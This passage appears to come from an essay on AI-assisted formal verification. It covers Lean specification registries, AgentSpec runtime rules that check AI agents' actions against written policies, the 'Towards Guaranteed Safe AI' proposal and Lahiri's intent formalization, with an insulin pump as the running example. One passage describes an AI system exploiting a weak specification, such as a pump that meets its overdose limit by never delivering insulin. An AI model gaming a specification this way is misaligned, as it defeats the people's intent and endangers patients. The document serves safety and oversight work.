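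Smaller projects can also keep the approved specification separate from the proof. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template for Lean projects that stores the statements to be proved in their own folder. Software compares the finished proofs with these statements, and human experts can sign off on the statements in an online registry. This deals with the fourth stage of the insulin pump example, where the proof loses its connection to the specification. It helps with the second stage, where the agent leaves out the hour, only if the expert notices the omission.

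Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. The company sells help with all three, but the evidence supports the claim. They also give a reason to formalize software with AI even when nobody has reviewed the specification, which is that doing so can expose bugs. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the verification company's software packages and got 16 sets of corrections for bugs from a few short prompts. A bug found this way is real even if the specification is doubtful, but a proof of correctness depends much more on the specification being right.

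### Written policies turned into rules for AI agents

Organisations that use AI agents often state their safety requirements as a written policy, such as "Never delete customer data without approval." For software to enforce the policy, somebody must turn it into rules that the software can check before the agent acts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

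For the deletion policy, the event would be a delete command and the response would be a request for approval. The condition that identifies customer data is the difficult part. A rule that checks for a folder called "customers" would miss a copy in a backup folder. As with the *person* signal in the robot cell, the rule can have the right logical form while the basic facts it relies on are wrong.

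The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for agents that control robots had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so about 4% of what they flagged was harmless, and they missed about 29% of the hazards. For agents that run code, the model's rules identified 87.26% of the risky code. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented the car from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

The robot rules were therefore too weak far more often than too strong, and people are less likely to notice weak rules.

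When people wrote the rules instead of o1, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous robot action and traffic violation in its tests, so the language itself was not the main obstacle. This comparison probably overstates how well people write rules, since it is easier to write them for known test cases than for whatever an agent may do next. The figures also measure how the rules performed, not how many of them departed from a policy. Another limitation is that o1 is now a very old model.

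### What "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" asks of a specification

A rule about deleting files restricts an agent's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets the more ambitious goal of proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantees should be quantitative, for example an upper limit on the probability of a particular harm.

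For the insulin pump, a specification of this kind might require that the patient's blood sugar stay above a dangerous level with probability at least 0.9999 over a year. This states the hazard more directly than "at most 10 units in any hour", which is only an estimate of what keeps the patient safe. The engineer no longer has to translate the hazard into a dose limit, but somebody now has to model the patient's body. If the model leaves out exercise, which lowers blood sugar, the proof can be valid while the patient is still in danger.

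Critics can object that people who make so many mistakes with short formulas can't specify safety in general. Supporters can reply that a team could instead specify a few severe harms for a single task, much as safety engineers already do, and use wide margins where the model is uncertain. That makes the proposal more plausible for an insulin pump or a chemical plant than for a general-purpose assistant, whose possible harms nobody can list.

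An AI system may also exploit a weak specification, which is a harder problem. In the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the code made up for the gaps in the specifications. A system that searches widely for any plan satisfying its specification gives no such protection. For instance, a pump that never delivers insulin would never cause low blood sugar through an overdose, but it would kill a patient who depends on it. The missing requirement here, an upper limit on blood sugar, is easy to see, but others won't be.

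The best reply is that people would be reviewing something much smaller than the AI system, and other AI systems could help them look for gaps. The Signal project suggests that this division of work is practical, since its trusted part was about 250 times smaller than its proofs. But that part was still 26,000 lines, which is a lot to review, and the CLEVER team approved many faulty specifications that were only a few lines long. AI reviewers may help more than another human reading would, as they did in the CLEVER audit, but they may also overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the specification.

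### Lahiri's proposals for checking intent

Lahiri proposes a more modest aim. Because most requests are incomplete, a tool should formalize the parts that people are most likely to misunderstand instead of trying to translate the whole request faithfully. Lahiri calls this "intent formalization" and describes four levels of effort. Tests specify the correct output for particular inputs. Code contracts are conditions that the program checks as it runs. Logical contracts, like those in Dafny, allow a proof that covers every input. At the most demanding level, an engineer writes a complete specification in a specialised language, and a tool generates the program from it.

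Early results exist for most of these levels. Postconditions that language models wrote from English descriptions caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. At the most demanding level, the 3DGen system turned the English standards for 20 network formats into specifications, then generated programs to read those formats. Each program always follows its specification. 3DGen also generates tests to help refine the specification, because it can still differ from the standard.

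Lahiri also wants tools to test specifications automatically, so people have less to review. In one evaluation, such tests found three specifications that human reviewers had labelled incorrectly and two with copying errors. When only the user can settle a question, a tool should ask first about the specifications likely to prevent the most bugs.

TiCoder, like *pick*, can't expose a mistake that all its candidates share, such as limiting the pump's single doses but not the hourly total. Generating more varied candidates would help, but Lahiri acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation for large programs.

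People can also give wrong answers. Even with TiCoder's help, developers got about one judgment in six wrong. Lahiri answers that teams can put in more effort where they need more reliability, moving from tests to contracts to proofs. That works for requirements somebody has already thought of, but a proof that single doses never exceed 10 units takes more work than a few tests and is no better at revealing a missing hourly limit.

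Lahiri also concedes that the results so far come mostly from self-contained functions. It isn't clear, for example, what the postcondition should be for code that responds to events at unpredictable times, as much of a pump's software does. Engineers also spend most of their time changing existing programs, where a request such as "handle the empty-input case" leaves out what must stay the same.

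Lahiri's most promising suggestion for a safety engineer may be to review invariants instead of separate contracts. ClassInvGen generates invariants for whole modules of C++ code, and Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. The insulin pump's invariant would be that the doses recorded in the last hour never total more than 10 units. This is almost identical to the engineer's original sentence, so the engineer would easily notice if "in the last hour" were missing. The engineer would still have to check that the log records what the pump delivered.
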